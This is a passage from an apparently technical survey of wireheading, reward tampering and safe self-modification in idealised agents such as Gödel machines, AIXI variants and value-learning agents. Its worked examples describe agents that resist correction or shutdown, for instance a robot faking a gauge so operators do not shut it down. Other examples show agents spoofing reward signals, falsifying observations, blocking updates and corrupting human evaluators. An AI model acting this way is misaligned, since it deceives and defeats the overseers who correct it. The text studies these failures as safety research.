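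The theorem is about policy changes, but it also covers the chess overwrite. A realistic agent judges a new utility function only by the actions its later selves will take because of it. Installing "return 1" is equivalent to installing a player that is indifferent between moves, and the value of doing so under $u_1$ is 10.

A realistic agent may still modify itself. It can switch to any policy that is equally good by $u_1$, even one that would play terribly in positions that its own moves will never bring about. The main advance on Hibbard's result is that Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent's program unchanged, but this is also true of ignorant agents, so that result does not distinguish realistic agents from ignorant ones.

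*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the paper as making one condition both necessary and sufficient for safe self-modification, namely that the agent judge possible futures by the utility function it has now. This omits the paper's second condition, that the agent anticipate the consequences of its modifications. The ignorant agent meets the first condition and is still at risk.

"Safe" here means safe as measured by $u_1$. Everitt, Filan and colleagues define an agent's performance as its expected $u_1$-utility and assume that $u_1$ captures what the designers want. They admit that this definition makes it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well.

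### The Gödel machine as a realistic agent

A Gödel machine has both features of a realistic agent, because inequality (2) uses the present utility function on both sides and its left side accounts for what the machine will actually do after the rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that the same test applies to changes in the target theorem itself. As with the bogus utility function, the machine could not validly prove that installing "return 1" is worthwhile, because its present utility function assigns that future a value of 10.

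An ignorant Gödel machine would be useless because it assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions after every rewrite. By the reasoning behind Theorem 15, the two sides of (2) would then be equal for any policy rewrite that did not itself reduce utility. The machine would never improve its policy under the strict target theorem, and it could accept any such rewrite under the relaxed one.

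However, Theorem 16 does not apply directly to the Gödel machine, because it assumes that the initial policy is already optimal. A Gödel machine may begin with a poor policy, and a proof of (2) guarantees only that a rewrite is better than continuing to search. The reward axioms also penalize computation, so the machine's utility depends partly on which code it runs. This dependence violates modification-independence, but it is necessary because saving computation is one of the machine's main reasons for rewriting itself.

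The chess agent triggers the bug by submitting a string, which for a Gödel machine would be an ordinary output through $y$. The machine's *check()* instruction examines only switchprogs, so if the initial policy were a hedonistic learner, it could submit that string as its next move and replace the utility function without any proof.

Schmidhuber's design assumes that outputs cannot rewrite $p$, since an interface that let them do so would make the hardware axioms false. This assumption may not hold for real machines. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. A proof searcher could predict such effects only if its axioms described them.

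### The same agent accepts a spoofed signal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that a realistic chess-playing agent would not replace its utility function with "return 1", even if it knew it could. They add in footnote 6 that this result does not cover the agent changing the chessboard program to give high reward without a win, or otherwise changing the percept that its utility function takes as input.

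Suppose that the chess agent can also splice a false signal into the line that carries its reward, so that $r_t = 1$ at every later step. A realistic agent whose utility is the latest reward now has three options:

| Option | Reward per step afterwards | Value by $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 0.6 | 60 |
| Overwrite the utility function | 0.1 | 10 |
| Spoof the reward signal | 1 | 100 |

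The agent refuses the overwrite but accepts the spoofing. It makes both decisions by predicting which rewards will arrive and adding them up with $u_1$.

A Gödel machine with the same discounted utility could prove (2) for the spoofing rewrite if it had no better option. Spoofing immediately is worth 100, and waiting a step is worth at most $0.6 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99.6$.

Theorem 16 then helps to preserve the tampering. The splice is an action in the world, not a self-modification, so it appears in $\check{h}$ and the theorem's assumptions still hold. The optimal initial policy now spoofs, and every successor the agent installs must do as well by $u_1$. A successor that removed the splice and went back to honest chess would be worth 60, less than spoofing, so the guarantee that excludes bad successors also excludes this one.

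This also limits Omohundro's claim that almost all systems would protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption" as well as their utility functions. The chess agent protects its function but corrupts the measurement, because a corrupted measurement is worth more to it. Omohundro recognises this problem in a later talk. If a chess robot's utility function rewards it for maximising an internal count of wins, he says, a subprogram can increase the count without playing. He adds that whether an agent has this weakness depends on how its designers formulate utility.

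### Scoring the future with the present reward program

The reward program evaluates the chess game, and $u_1$ only passes on the number it produces. The agent defends $u_1$ but not the reward program, because $u_1$ accepts the output of whichever reward program is running at the time.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model this by giving the reward program its own variable, $\Theta_t$, which can change from step to step. The reward in state $S_t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. A standard reinforcement learning agent deciding at step $k$ maximises the first of the following sums, and an agent that uses what they call current reward function optimisation maximises the second:

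$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The first sum scores each future state with the reward program in force at that time, while the second uses the present program for all of them. This is the difference between a hedonistic and a realistic agent, applied to the reward program instead of the utility function. An agent can therefore be realistic about the utility function in its own code and still behave hedonistically towards a reward program outside that code, because its utility function returns the reward it receives.

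Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit Schmidhuber with the idea of scoring the future with the present reward function, and say he may have been the first to encounter the problem. The credit is accurate for a Gödel machine whose reward program is part of its utility function, but not for equation (1) when the reward program runs outside the machine. Equation (1) adds up the rewards that arrive, regardless of what has happened to the program that sends them.

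The test case is a gridworld in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each either $-1$ or $+1$, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The agent can flip a parameter by standing on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks, and a visit to the user's tile corrects them. A standard agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward program, and foresees how changing the program would affect its later choices, leaves the parameter tiles alone.

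This result assumes that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the program carries no information about how the world works. If other agents could read the program, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The agent might also change the program if the user's reaction would teach it something useful.

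### What falsified observations are still worth

So far, we have assumed that the reward program receives the true state of the world as input. Usually it receives only observations, such as a camera image or a meter reading. The agent can then leave the program intact and feed it false data. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from tampering with the reward function.

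They give an algorithm for this setting. For each possible policy, the agent predicts the observations that it would receive, scores them with its present reward program and picks the policy with the highest total. For a Gödel machine, a simple version of this utility encoding would be

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} R_0(x(\tau)) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right],$$

where $R_0$ is a copy of the present reward program, written into the utility axiom, and $x(\tau)$ is the input that arrives at cycle $\tau$. The formula is not in either paper, but Schmidhuber's framework allows it.

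Suppose the chess agent's reward program gives 1 for any description of the game that shows a win, and the agent can intercept the description before the program reads it. The discounted values are then as follows.

| What the agent does | Value as received reward | Value when the present program scores predicted observations |
|---|---|---|
| Plays honestly | 60 | 60 |
| Rewrites the reward program to return 1 | 100 | 60 at most |
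| Splices a false reward into the line after the program | 100 | 60 at most |
| Sends itself and the program false reports of won games | 100 | 100 |

Rewriting the program no longer brings any gain, because the agent will use the old program to score whatever it sees afterwards. By that score, the results it expects are worth 60 if it expects to go on playing honestly, and 10 if it expects the rewrite to make it careless. A false reward inserted after the program brings no gain either, since the agent no longer counts the rewards it receives.

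Falsified reports are still worth 100 because the present program would score them as wins, and the agent correctly predicts this. The worked proof for the fuel-hunting robot also still holds, but the robot would have to splice its signal into the cable between the running-time meter and the reward program instead of the cable after the program. If the set-up time and chance of success are the same as before, and the program gives full reward for the false reading, the left side of (2) is still at least 931.

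In a second gridworld, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues let the agent tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward program counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

When an agent and its reward program use the same observations, the agent has less reason to falsify them because it may need accurate ones itself, like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. If the reward program has its own camera, the agent no longer has this reason to hold back, because it can falsify that camera's image without affecting its own view.

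A better reward program could in principle remove the gain. If the program takes the agent's full history of actions as input, as well as its observations, it can detect when the agent has fetched a fake diamond. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue that some such program avoids the problem whenever a fixed policy reliably does the task, since it can reward only that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward only an agent that took one step up, went right and then stopped. But they point out that a designer who could write that program could usually write the policy directly. A useful reward program has to recognise success that its designers did not plan step by step, which makes it possible for an agent to get reward without doing the task.

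### An agent that resists correction

A realistic agent refuses a good overwrite for the same reason it refuses a bad one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues say that the agent will resist if its designers discover that $u_1$ was wrong and try to replace it. The spoofing chess agent would lose 40 if someone repaired its reward line or gave it a utility function that led it to remove the splice and play honestly. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent that leaves the parameter tiles alone also avoids the user, so it keeps collecting rocks.

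Realistic agents may also remove features that their designers added. Random exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so an agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. If the designers meant the agent's utility function to change as it learned more about their wishes, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates resistance of this kind in a toy model of a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to change when people press the button. If it never lobbies, they press it at the end of step 6. An agent whose lobbying can delay the press by only a tenth of a step still lobbies once, which moves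 the press to the end of step 7. It gives up one petrol car, worth 2, and gains 10 from building petrol cars for an extra step.

If electric cars earn 2 after the press, the agent makes 20 a step either way and stops lobbying. If they earn 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman proposes a safety layer that calculates the balancing payment at the moment of the press, so the designers don't have to guess it in advance. He proves that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile universes, and finds that agents have a reason to protect its key parts.

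Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider another remedy, which is to have the agent ignore how a change to its reward program would affect its later choices. In the gridworld, such an agent neither flips the parameters nor avoids the user. Like the ignorant agent, it is indifferent to changes in its reward program, so it does not protect the program from accidents, but it also lets the user correct it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the program from accidents or to let the user change it. The designers of a Gödel machine would have to limit the indifference to changes in the reward program, because a machine that ignored the effects of all its rewrites could never prove that one was an improvement.

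## A machine scored on the state of the world

False reports of won games were still worth 100 to the chess agent, because its reward program scored the reports and had no other information about the game. Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should work out what is probably happening in the world and score that instead. He gives the example of his own dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges how happy they are from that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

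### From inputs to a model, and from the model to a score

Hibbard's agent computes the utility of a history $h$ of actions and observations in two steps. It first picks the program $q_0$ that best explains the history, and then scores what that program implies about the world:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,2^{-|q|}, \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

$P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would have produced these observations in response to these actions, and $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs have an advantage. Each $z$ is one possible history of the program's internal states, which represent the parts of the world the agent cannot see. If a fuel delivery scores 1 and the model gives a 0.9 probability that the last delivery arrived, that delivery adds 0.9 to the agent's utility.

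The designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model, so they write a specification, such as "the fuel in the storage tank", for the agent to match to some part of $q_0$ later. The agent only learns until some step $M$, then switches to the utility function its designers want. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps exploring. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in every conceivable environment, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what the agent will find.

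### Fuel delivered instead of reward received

Suppose the fuel-hunting robot now has to deliver fuel to a storage tank, and a gauge on the tank sends the robot its reward through a cable. Its utility axiom ignores the reward and counts the units of fuel delivered, at most one a step. (The numbers here are invented, and Hibbard does not discuss this case.) The robot has 1,000 steps left, and honest work delivers 0.6 units a step. A candidate switchprog would spend 20 steps splicing a false signal into the cable and then tend the splice, delivering only 0.1 units a step. The two courses are worth

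$$0.1 \times 980 = 98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 1{,}000 = 600.$$

The unchanged machine is worth at least 600, because it will keep doing its task without tampering unless it finds something better. Inequality (2) is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The chance that the splice works no longer matters, because even a perfect splice delivers no fuel. The rewrite could satisfy the inequality only if it left the robot delivering more than about 0.61 units a step, which would make it an improvement at the task.

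Scoring the machine on the state of the world removes its motive to collect fake reward, but it can still have a reason to fake the gauge if the people who can shut it down rely on the gauge. Suppose the operators will shut the robot down after 400 steps unless the gauge shows faster deliveries. Honest work alone is then worth $0.6 \times 400 = 240$, while splicing the cable and otherwise working honestly is worth $0.6 \times 980 = 588$. The splice takes 20 steps whenever the robot does it, so the rewrite does not pass under the strict theorem until the last moment at which the splice could still be ready in time.

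### Why the delusion box brings no gain

Hibbard replies to Ring and Orseau with two small examples. In one, the world contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value, and it can switch on a delusion box that shows it a bit of its own choosing. With the box off, the agent is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It would average only 0.5 with the box always on, because it would have to guess at every step, so it leaves the box off. In the other example, the score depends on a variable that the agent never sees directly, and the agent again leaves the box off.

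His general reason is that the agent needs accurate estimates, which require continued observation. That is right for his examples, where the agent scores by guessing correctly, but the robot's case is slightly different. Suppose the robot gives a 0.3 probability that its last delivery arrived. If it programs a box to show a full tank, it knows that the picture will appear whether or not the fuel is there, so its estimate stays at 0.3. If it checks the real tank instead, its estimate has a 0.3 chance of rising to 1 and a 0.7 chance of falling to 0, which also averages 0.3. Checking is useful only because the robot can act on what it sees, for instance by delivering the fuel again.

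An agent that would learn nothing by looking is therefore indifferent to using the box. Hibbard notes that this happens in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model. It also happens in his example, although he does not mention it. The agent only has to look on the step when the bit is redrawn, so it loses nothing by using the box on the other three. A Gödel machine has no grounds to install such a policy under the strict target theorem, but it may do so under the relaxed one.

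Hibbard says that he has shown two examples and has not proved anything about a broad class of agents. Both examples also depend on the agent having learned the right model.

### A model that confuses the tank with its gauge

If the gauge has always been correct, a model in which the gauge reading is the amount of fuel predicts every input as well as a model that has a separate variable for each, and it is shorter. If the extra variable takes 20 bits to describe, the factor $2^{-|q|}$ favours the mistaken model by about a million to one. The agent would match "the fuel in the storage tank" to the gauge reading, and splicing the cable would count as delivering fuel. With a 95% chance of success, the plan would be worth 931 again.

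The agents in Hibbard's examples avoid this mistake because they use the delusion box during training. When they switch it off, the original pattern resumes with its count intact, so something other than the visible bits must have been storing it. The robot would need similar experience, such as disturbing the gauge and then seeing the old reading return. Keeping a robot away from its reward channel during training prevents it from learning that the channel and the task are separate.

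Doubt would help. Let $w$ be the weight that the machine gives to the mistaken model. Tampering is then worth $931w + 98(1-w)$, which exceeds 600 only if $w$ is above about 0.603. Suppose $w$ is 0.7, and that the robot can spend 10 steps dipping a rod into the tank to find out which model is right. Tampering at once is worth about 681, while testing first is worth

$$0.7 \times 0.95 \times 970 + 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 990 \approx 823.$$

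The machine chooses the test, learns that the gauge is only a measuring device, and goes back to work. For a machine that counts received reward, this kind of test revealed only whether tampering would succeed. But Hibbard's first step keeps a single program and discards the rest, so an agent that follows it exactly behaves as if $w$ were 1 and assigns no value to the test. His agent can keep learning after training and may correct the mistake, but it may splice the cable first.

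Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that the agent needs an accurate model and adds that an inaccurate one leads to "serious failures much simpler than wireheading". For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for errors that show up in ordinary work, because designers would notice and fix them. The error about the gauge doesn't show up there, because a robot that makes it can drive, find depots and deliver fuel perfectly well until it learns to splice a cable.

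### Control over the memory and the model

The agent stores its record of past inputs and its model of the world in memory, where a switchprog can overwrite them. Whether this raises its total score depends on which model the utility axiom uses to evaluate later steps. If the axiom uses whatever model is installed at the time, the agent could spend 10 steps installing one in which the storage tank is always filling, and then score 1 per step for the remaining 990. If the axiom uses a fixed copy of the present model and the inputs that actually arrive, overwriting the working copy gains nothing.

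| What the utility axiom adds up | Honest work | Best tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 600 | 931 |
| Fuel delivered, by an accurate fixed model | 600 | 98 |
| Fuel delivered, by a fixed model that confuses tank and gauge | 600 | 931 |
| Fuel delivered, by whatever model is installed at the time | 600 | 990 |

The computer scientist Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy quotes, likewise argues that an agent that judges by its current utility function would not edit its memories to fool its future self, because the result would not score highly under that function. Dewey also expects a well-designed function to detect tampering with the sensors, since the agent's history would contain evidence of it.

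Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse rewards based on the agent's beliefs, an idea they credit to Hibbard. One problem is that two models can encode the same belief differently. A 90% confidence in the first of two states might be the pair (0.9, 0.1) in one model and (0.1, 0.9) in another. If the agent switched from the first model to the second, a reward program written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its model, or to change the reward program to match the new one. An agent that ignores how a new model would affect its later choices has no reason to preserve or change its model. Both results assume a fixed reward program and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions.

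Even then, the reward program has to read the beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the program misreads. The inputs must also reveal progress on the task at least sometimes. In the gridworld with fake diamonds taped to the camera, the agent can clear its view again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps its model predict future observations.

Holding the model fixed causes a problem, because the first model will be wrong about many things. Suppose it counts any liquid in the storage tank as fuel, and the robot can deliver lake water at 0.9 units a step. After 100 steps, an update is due that would correct this error and send the robot back to delivering fuel at 0.6. Under the present model, accepting the update is worth $90 + 540 = 630$, and blocking it is worth about 900. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes this conflict. Updates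 are part of the agent's definition, but an agent that maximises its current, approximate utility may act to remove them. The book's first remedy is to split the agent into two programs. The first observes and builds a model, without acting, for as long as the designers choose. The second then starts to act on that model. This improves the first model but does not remove the motive to keep any remaining errors.

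### Writing down a vague task

Fuel in a tank is easy to specify, but "look after the people in the camp" is much harder. Hibbard's own example specification is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in a model that no person wrote.

In the 2012 post *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch calls specifying utility "strictly harder" than specifying reward. Any reward scheme can be turned into a utility function by adding up the rewards, but a utility function over the world has to be ready before the agent starts, while a person who hands out reward can wait and see what the agent does. Heinisch also calls the utility approach strictly safer. That goes too far, since a utility function that adds up rewards is exactly as unsafe as the rewards. One commenter objected that the machine still has only sensory data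 to tell real utility from apparent utility.

Yampolskiy shows that a written goal can go badly wrong even if nobody tampers with a sensor. A machine told to "make all people happy" could comply by killing everyone, since no unhappy people would be left. He quotes an attempt by the Open-Source Wish Project to word a wish for immortality safely. The wish specifies how fast injuries should heal, limits days of illness and defines "year" by an international standard, yet the project still lists many corrections. If a Gödel machine's utility axiom contained such a mistake, its proof would be valid, its model could be accurate, and it would bring about exactly what its designers wrote, so the mistake would not be tampering.

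Hibbard's book argues that people cannot write down their values as rules. It cites experiments in which men chose between two photographs of women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. The book compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs that followed rules written by linguists. The book therefore has the agent learn a model of the people and ask the simulated people how much they value each possible future, on a scale from 0 to 1. A future's utility is the average of their answers.

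### When people produce the score

An agent scored by people's answers can raise its score by changing the people. The book illustrates this with a machine that performs brain surgery on a man so that he will always be satisfied. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator.

The book's first solution is to have people today evaluate the future world. The agent would then gain nothing by altering people, because their later answers would not count. But if the agent's definition also tells it to adopt newer values periodically, the agent has a reason to remove that instruction, just as the robot has a reason to block its update. If the agent always uses the latest values, it again has a motive to alter people.

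*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent meant to avoid this dilemma by learning from the value of its past actions. For each past step $i$, the agent computes how much utility followed and stores the result as if it were another observation. It then learns a single model that predicts both its inputs and these values, and picks the action with the highest predicted value. This also lets the agent estimate the benefit of more computing power without simulating a more powerful version of itself.

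To detect corruption, the agent values the same stretch of history twice. Let $h_j$ be the history up to step $j$, and let $u_{\text{human}}(h_l, h_k, h_j)$ be the value that people at step $k$ would give to the world of step $j$, simulated with the model learned by step $l$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and the present step $t$, the value of what followed action $i$ is

$$pv_t(i, l, k) = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^{\,t-i+1}} \sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,u_{\text{human}}(h_l, h_k, h_j),$$

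and the agent calculates the difference

$$\delta_t(i-1, n) = pv_t(i, i-1, n) - pv_t(i, i-1, i-1).$$

The first term uses people's values at some later step $n$, and the second uses their values just before the action. The events and the model are the same in both, so a positive difference means people have become easier to please. If they have, the action gets a value of 0. Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The strictest allows no increase at any later step, another allows no increase on average, and the third allows no upward trend.

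Suppose people in the camp would have valued the coming month at 0.5. The robot puts a sedative in the water, and afterwards they value the same month at 0.9. The difference is 0.4, so the action scores 0. If the robot instead repairs the heating, and people would rate the warmer month at 0.8 both before and after the repair, the difference is 0 and the repair scores 0.8.

The test compares before with after, which does not establish what caused the change. If people became more contented at step 500 for reasons unrelated to the agent, every earlier action would show a positive difference and fail all three versions of the test. An action that taught people to enjoy something new would also fail. The agent would also need an accurate model of people, which is much harder to build than a model of a storage tank.

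Hibbard does not claim a guarantee, because the zeros apply to past actions and the agent has to generalise from them to actions it has never tried. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that it always will, and suggests estimating the probability instead. An estimate suits a learning agent better than a Gödel machine, which would need a proof about a particular new rewrite. If the machine's axioms stated its learned predictions as facts, one bad generalisation could become a premise in a valid proof that altering people is worthwhile.

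### Whether a capable optimiser would corrupt its own utility

Dewey's argument belongs to a wider consensus that Yampolskiy disputes. Yampolskiy also quotes Omohundro, who argues that a chess machine able to inflate its own count of wins would not do so if its internal model represented "games of chess" and "winning" correctly, because it would see that inflating the count wins no games. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not now want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them after taking it.

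Yampolskiy objects that the Gandhi argument assumes Gandhi knows what the pill does. An agent would have to predict a pill's effects over as much of the future as it cares about, in a world too complicated to predict perfectly. He therefore warns that even a 99% accurate agent would soon go astray. But an agent can leave unknown pills alone, as a Gödel machine does by default.

He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design would realise that its real aim is to fulfil goals in general, and would then choose easier ones. Inequality (2) includes no such aim, and an easier goal would fail the test for the same reason as the bogus utility function. The suggestion fits an agent built to satisfy whatever goal it holds at the time, like the hedonistic agent of the last section. Heinisch had already sketched such an agent in 2012 and said that it would sometimes accept the simpleton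 gambit. A commenter proposed an agent that is in effect the realistic agent, which refuses the gambit.

So the reply succeeds against the claim that capable agents will want to corrupt their utility. It is weaker against Yampolskiy's more modest conclusion that a system trying to serve its current goal may corrupt it by mistake, because Omohundro's and Hibbard's replies both depend on the word "correctly". Proof does not prevent this kind of mistake. If an axiom identifies the tank with its gauge, every valid proof inherits the error, and a faster or more careful proof searcher will only find the tampering rewrite sooner.

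### General utility functions for universal agents

Most theory about ideal agents still assumes reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines a measure of intelligence on which AIXI scores highest, and presents AIXI as the agent that maximises expected cumulative reward across all computable environments.

 

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward sum with a much wider class of utility functions. They give safety as one motive, because an agent that maximises reward would have reason to seek power over the people who administer the reward. Their agent assigns a utility to every possible history of actions and percepts and maximises expected utility under a weighted mixture of environments. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the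 future have little effect on utility.

Their example of what can go wrong without continuity is an agent that earns $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best. A machine with at most 1,000 steps left and finitely many possible inputs cannot have this problem.

The result allows for Hibbard's proposal but doesn't settle whether it works. A discounted sum of his model-based scores is a continuous function of the history, but so is a discounted sum of received rewards, and an agent that maximizes received rewards still has reason to tamper. The mixture has one advantage over Hibbard's single best program, which is that it would preserve doubt about the gauge. But the designers would have to identify "the fuel in the storage tank" inside every program in the mixture, including programs that describe the world in completely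 different terms.

These agents are also separate from the world they model, so the theorem does not cover an agent that overwrites its own memory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a variant of AIXI fails in some of the ways critics had predicted for an agent that is part of its environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an unlucky prior can also keep AIXI from learning to abandon a fixed, suboptimal policy, provided the policy does tolerably well. A robot with such a prior might never dip the rod into the tank.

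All of this assumes that someone writes down the utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its own goal. It adds that a theory that could predict the agent's goal from its training has yet to be developed.

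## A machine that treats reward as evidence about its goal

A machine scored on the state of the world has no motive to fake reward, but its designers must write the scoring rule in advance, which they can avoid by giving it reward to maximize instead. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter tried to keep both advantages in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which it tries to maximize. They show that this alone does not remove the motive to tamper, but that adding a restriction on the agent's actions does.

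Daniel Dewey introduced the idea of learning a utility function in 2011 and called it value learning. His agent weights each of many candidate utility functions by its probability, given what the agent has observed. Dewey left the designers to choose the rule that turns observations into probabilities, and whether the agent tampers depends on that rule. Everitt and Hutter supply a concrete rule in which the observation is a reward.

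### Two beliefs about the same reward

The model covers a single action and a single reward. The agent takes action $a$ and the world ends up in state $s$. An evaluator with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues the inner reward, $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent receives only

$$r = d_s(\check{r}),$$

where the delusion function $d_s$ works like the delusion box but changes only the reward. If the robot has spliced a signal into the cable, for example, $d_s$ might return 1 for every input.

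The agent holds two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts what will happen. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state, which accounts for anything the agent knows about spliced cables.

The second, $C$, concerns the goal. It starts from a prior weight $C(u)$ on each candidate utility function and gives each reward the probability

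$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_u C(u)\,[u(s) = r],$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. So $C(r \mid s)$ is the combined weight of the candidates that score state $s$ at exactly $r$. When a reward arrives, the agent discards every candidate that disagrees with it:

$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s) = r]}{C(r \mid s)}.$$

This update should use the inner reward, but the agent never sees it. Everitt and Hutter use the observed reward instead and justify this afterwards.

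### Why learning from reward is not enough

The value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, scored with the beliefs that the agent will hold once the reward has arrived:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\,u(s).$$

In the last sum, the only candidates left after the update are those with $u(s) = r$, so their average value for the state is $r$. The formula then reduces to $\sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,r$, which is ordinary expected reward. An unconstrained agent of this kind therefore tampers whenever a reward maximiser would.

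In a chess example from the paper, the agent gives a weight of 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a lost game at $-1$, and 1/3 to a rival function, which scores it at $+1$. Both score a neutral position at 0. The agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. That reading rules out the true function, so the agent values the lost game at 1, even though losing was worth $-1/3$ by its original beliefs.

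### Actions that keep the two beliefs in agreement

In an untampered state, $B$ and $C$ should give the same probabilities, because the reward that arrives is the one the evaluator issued. A spliced cable makes them differ. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if, for every reward $r$,

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s).$$

The constrained agent picks the action with the highest $V(a)$ among these. The designers only have to compare two probabilities, so they don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the cable in the agent's model of the world.

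Theorem 14 states that for such actions the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Since $u(s)$ does not depend on $r$, we can regroup the sums so that each $u(s)$ is multiplied by $\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r)$. This is the average weight that the agent expects to give $u$ after seeing the reward.
2. The action is consistency-preserving, so we can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$.
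3. We substitute the update rule for $C(u \mid s, r)$. Its denominator cancels the $C(r \mid s)$ from step 2 and leaves $\sum_r C(u)\,[u(s) = r]$.
4. Each candidate gives the state exactly one score, so the bracket equals 1 for one value of $r$ and 0 for the rest. The sum is $C(u)$.

The formula no longer contains the reward, only the expected utility of the state under the agent's prior beliefs about its goal, and faking a signal doesn't raise that utility.

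The agent can still learn from the reward it gets. Steps 2 to 4 show only that its average belief afterwards equals its belief beforehand. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a fridge, where deciding to look inside should not change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They adapted the principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which concerns agents that steer what they learn about their values, for instance by phrasing a question to get the answer they prefer.

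### A drum of diesel and a spliced cable

This example uses two states and invented numbers. In both states, the robot has delivered a drum of diesel. Its operators may want diesel, in which case the delivery scores 1, or only petrol, in which case it scores 0. The robot gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. The cable is intact in the honest state, while in the tampered state the robot has spliced in a signal that always reads 1.

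| | Honest state | Tampered state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reward 1 according to $B$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of reward 1 according to $C$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected weight on "they want diesel" afterwards | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value to the unconstrained agent | 0.5 | 1 |
| Consistency-preserving | Yes | No |

The unconstrained robot splices the cable because the false reading would convince it that diesel was right. The constrained robot cannot choose to splice the cable. Even if it could, the drum would be worth 0.5 in either state according to its prior beliefs.

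The constraint compares only probabilities, not what produces the reward. Suppose the robot splices in a random generator that outputs 1 half the time. $B$ and $C$ then agree, so the action is permitted, although the reward now carries no information about what the operators want. Theorem 14 still holds, and the robot gains nothing from the generator in a single step, but it has no reason to avoid the generator either. Everitt and Hutter expect their agent to prefer more informative rewards, since altering a signal can never add information to it. That expectation fails here because the update rule treats a random reading as if it came from the evaluator.

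### Twenty states and ten utility functions

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states with one of four delusion functions, which leave the reward unchanged, reverse its sign, fix it at $-3$ or fix it at 3. Rewards are whole numbers from $-3$ to 3. The ten candidate utility functions are built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and the simpler ones have more prior weight. The agent can move directly to any state.

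The reward maximiser always chose a state that fixed the reward at 3. The constrained agent first worked out $C$ from $B$ to high precision, using two states known to be untampered. It then chose among the permitted actions, which led only to untampered states under most parameter settings. Even reversing the sign was usually ruled out, because the candidates were not symmetric around zero.

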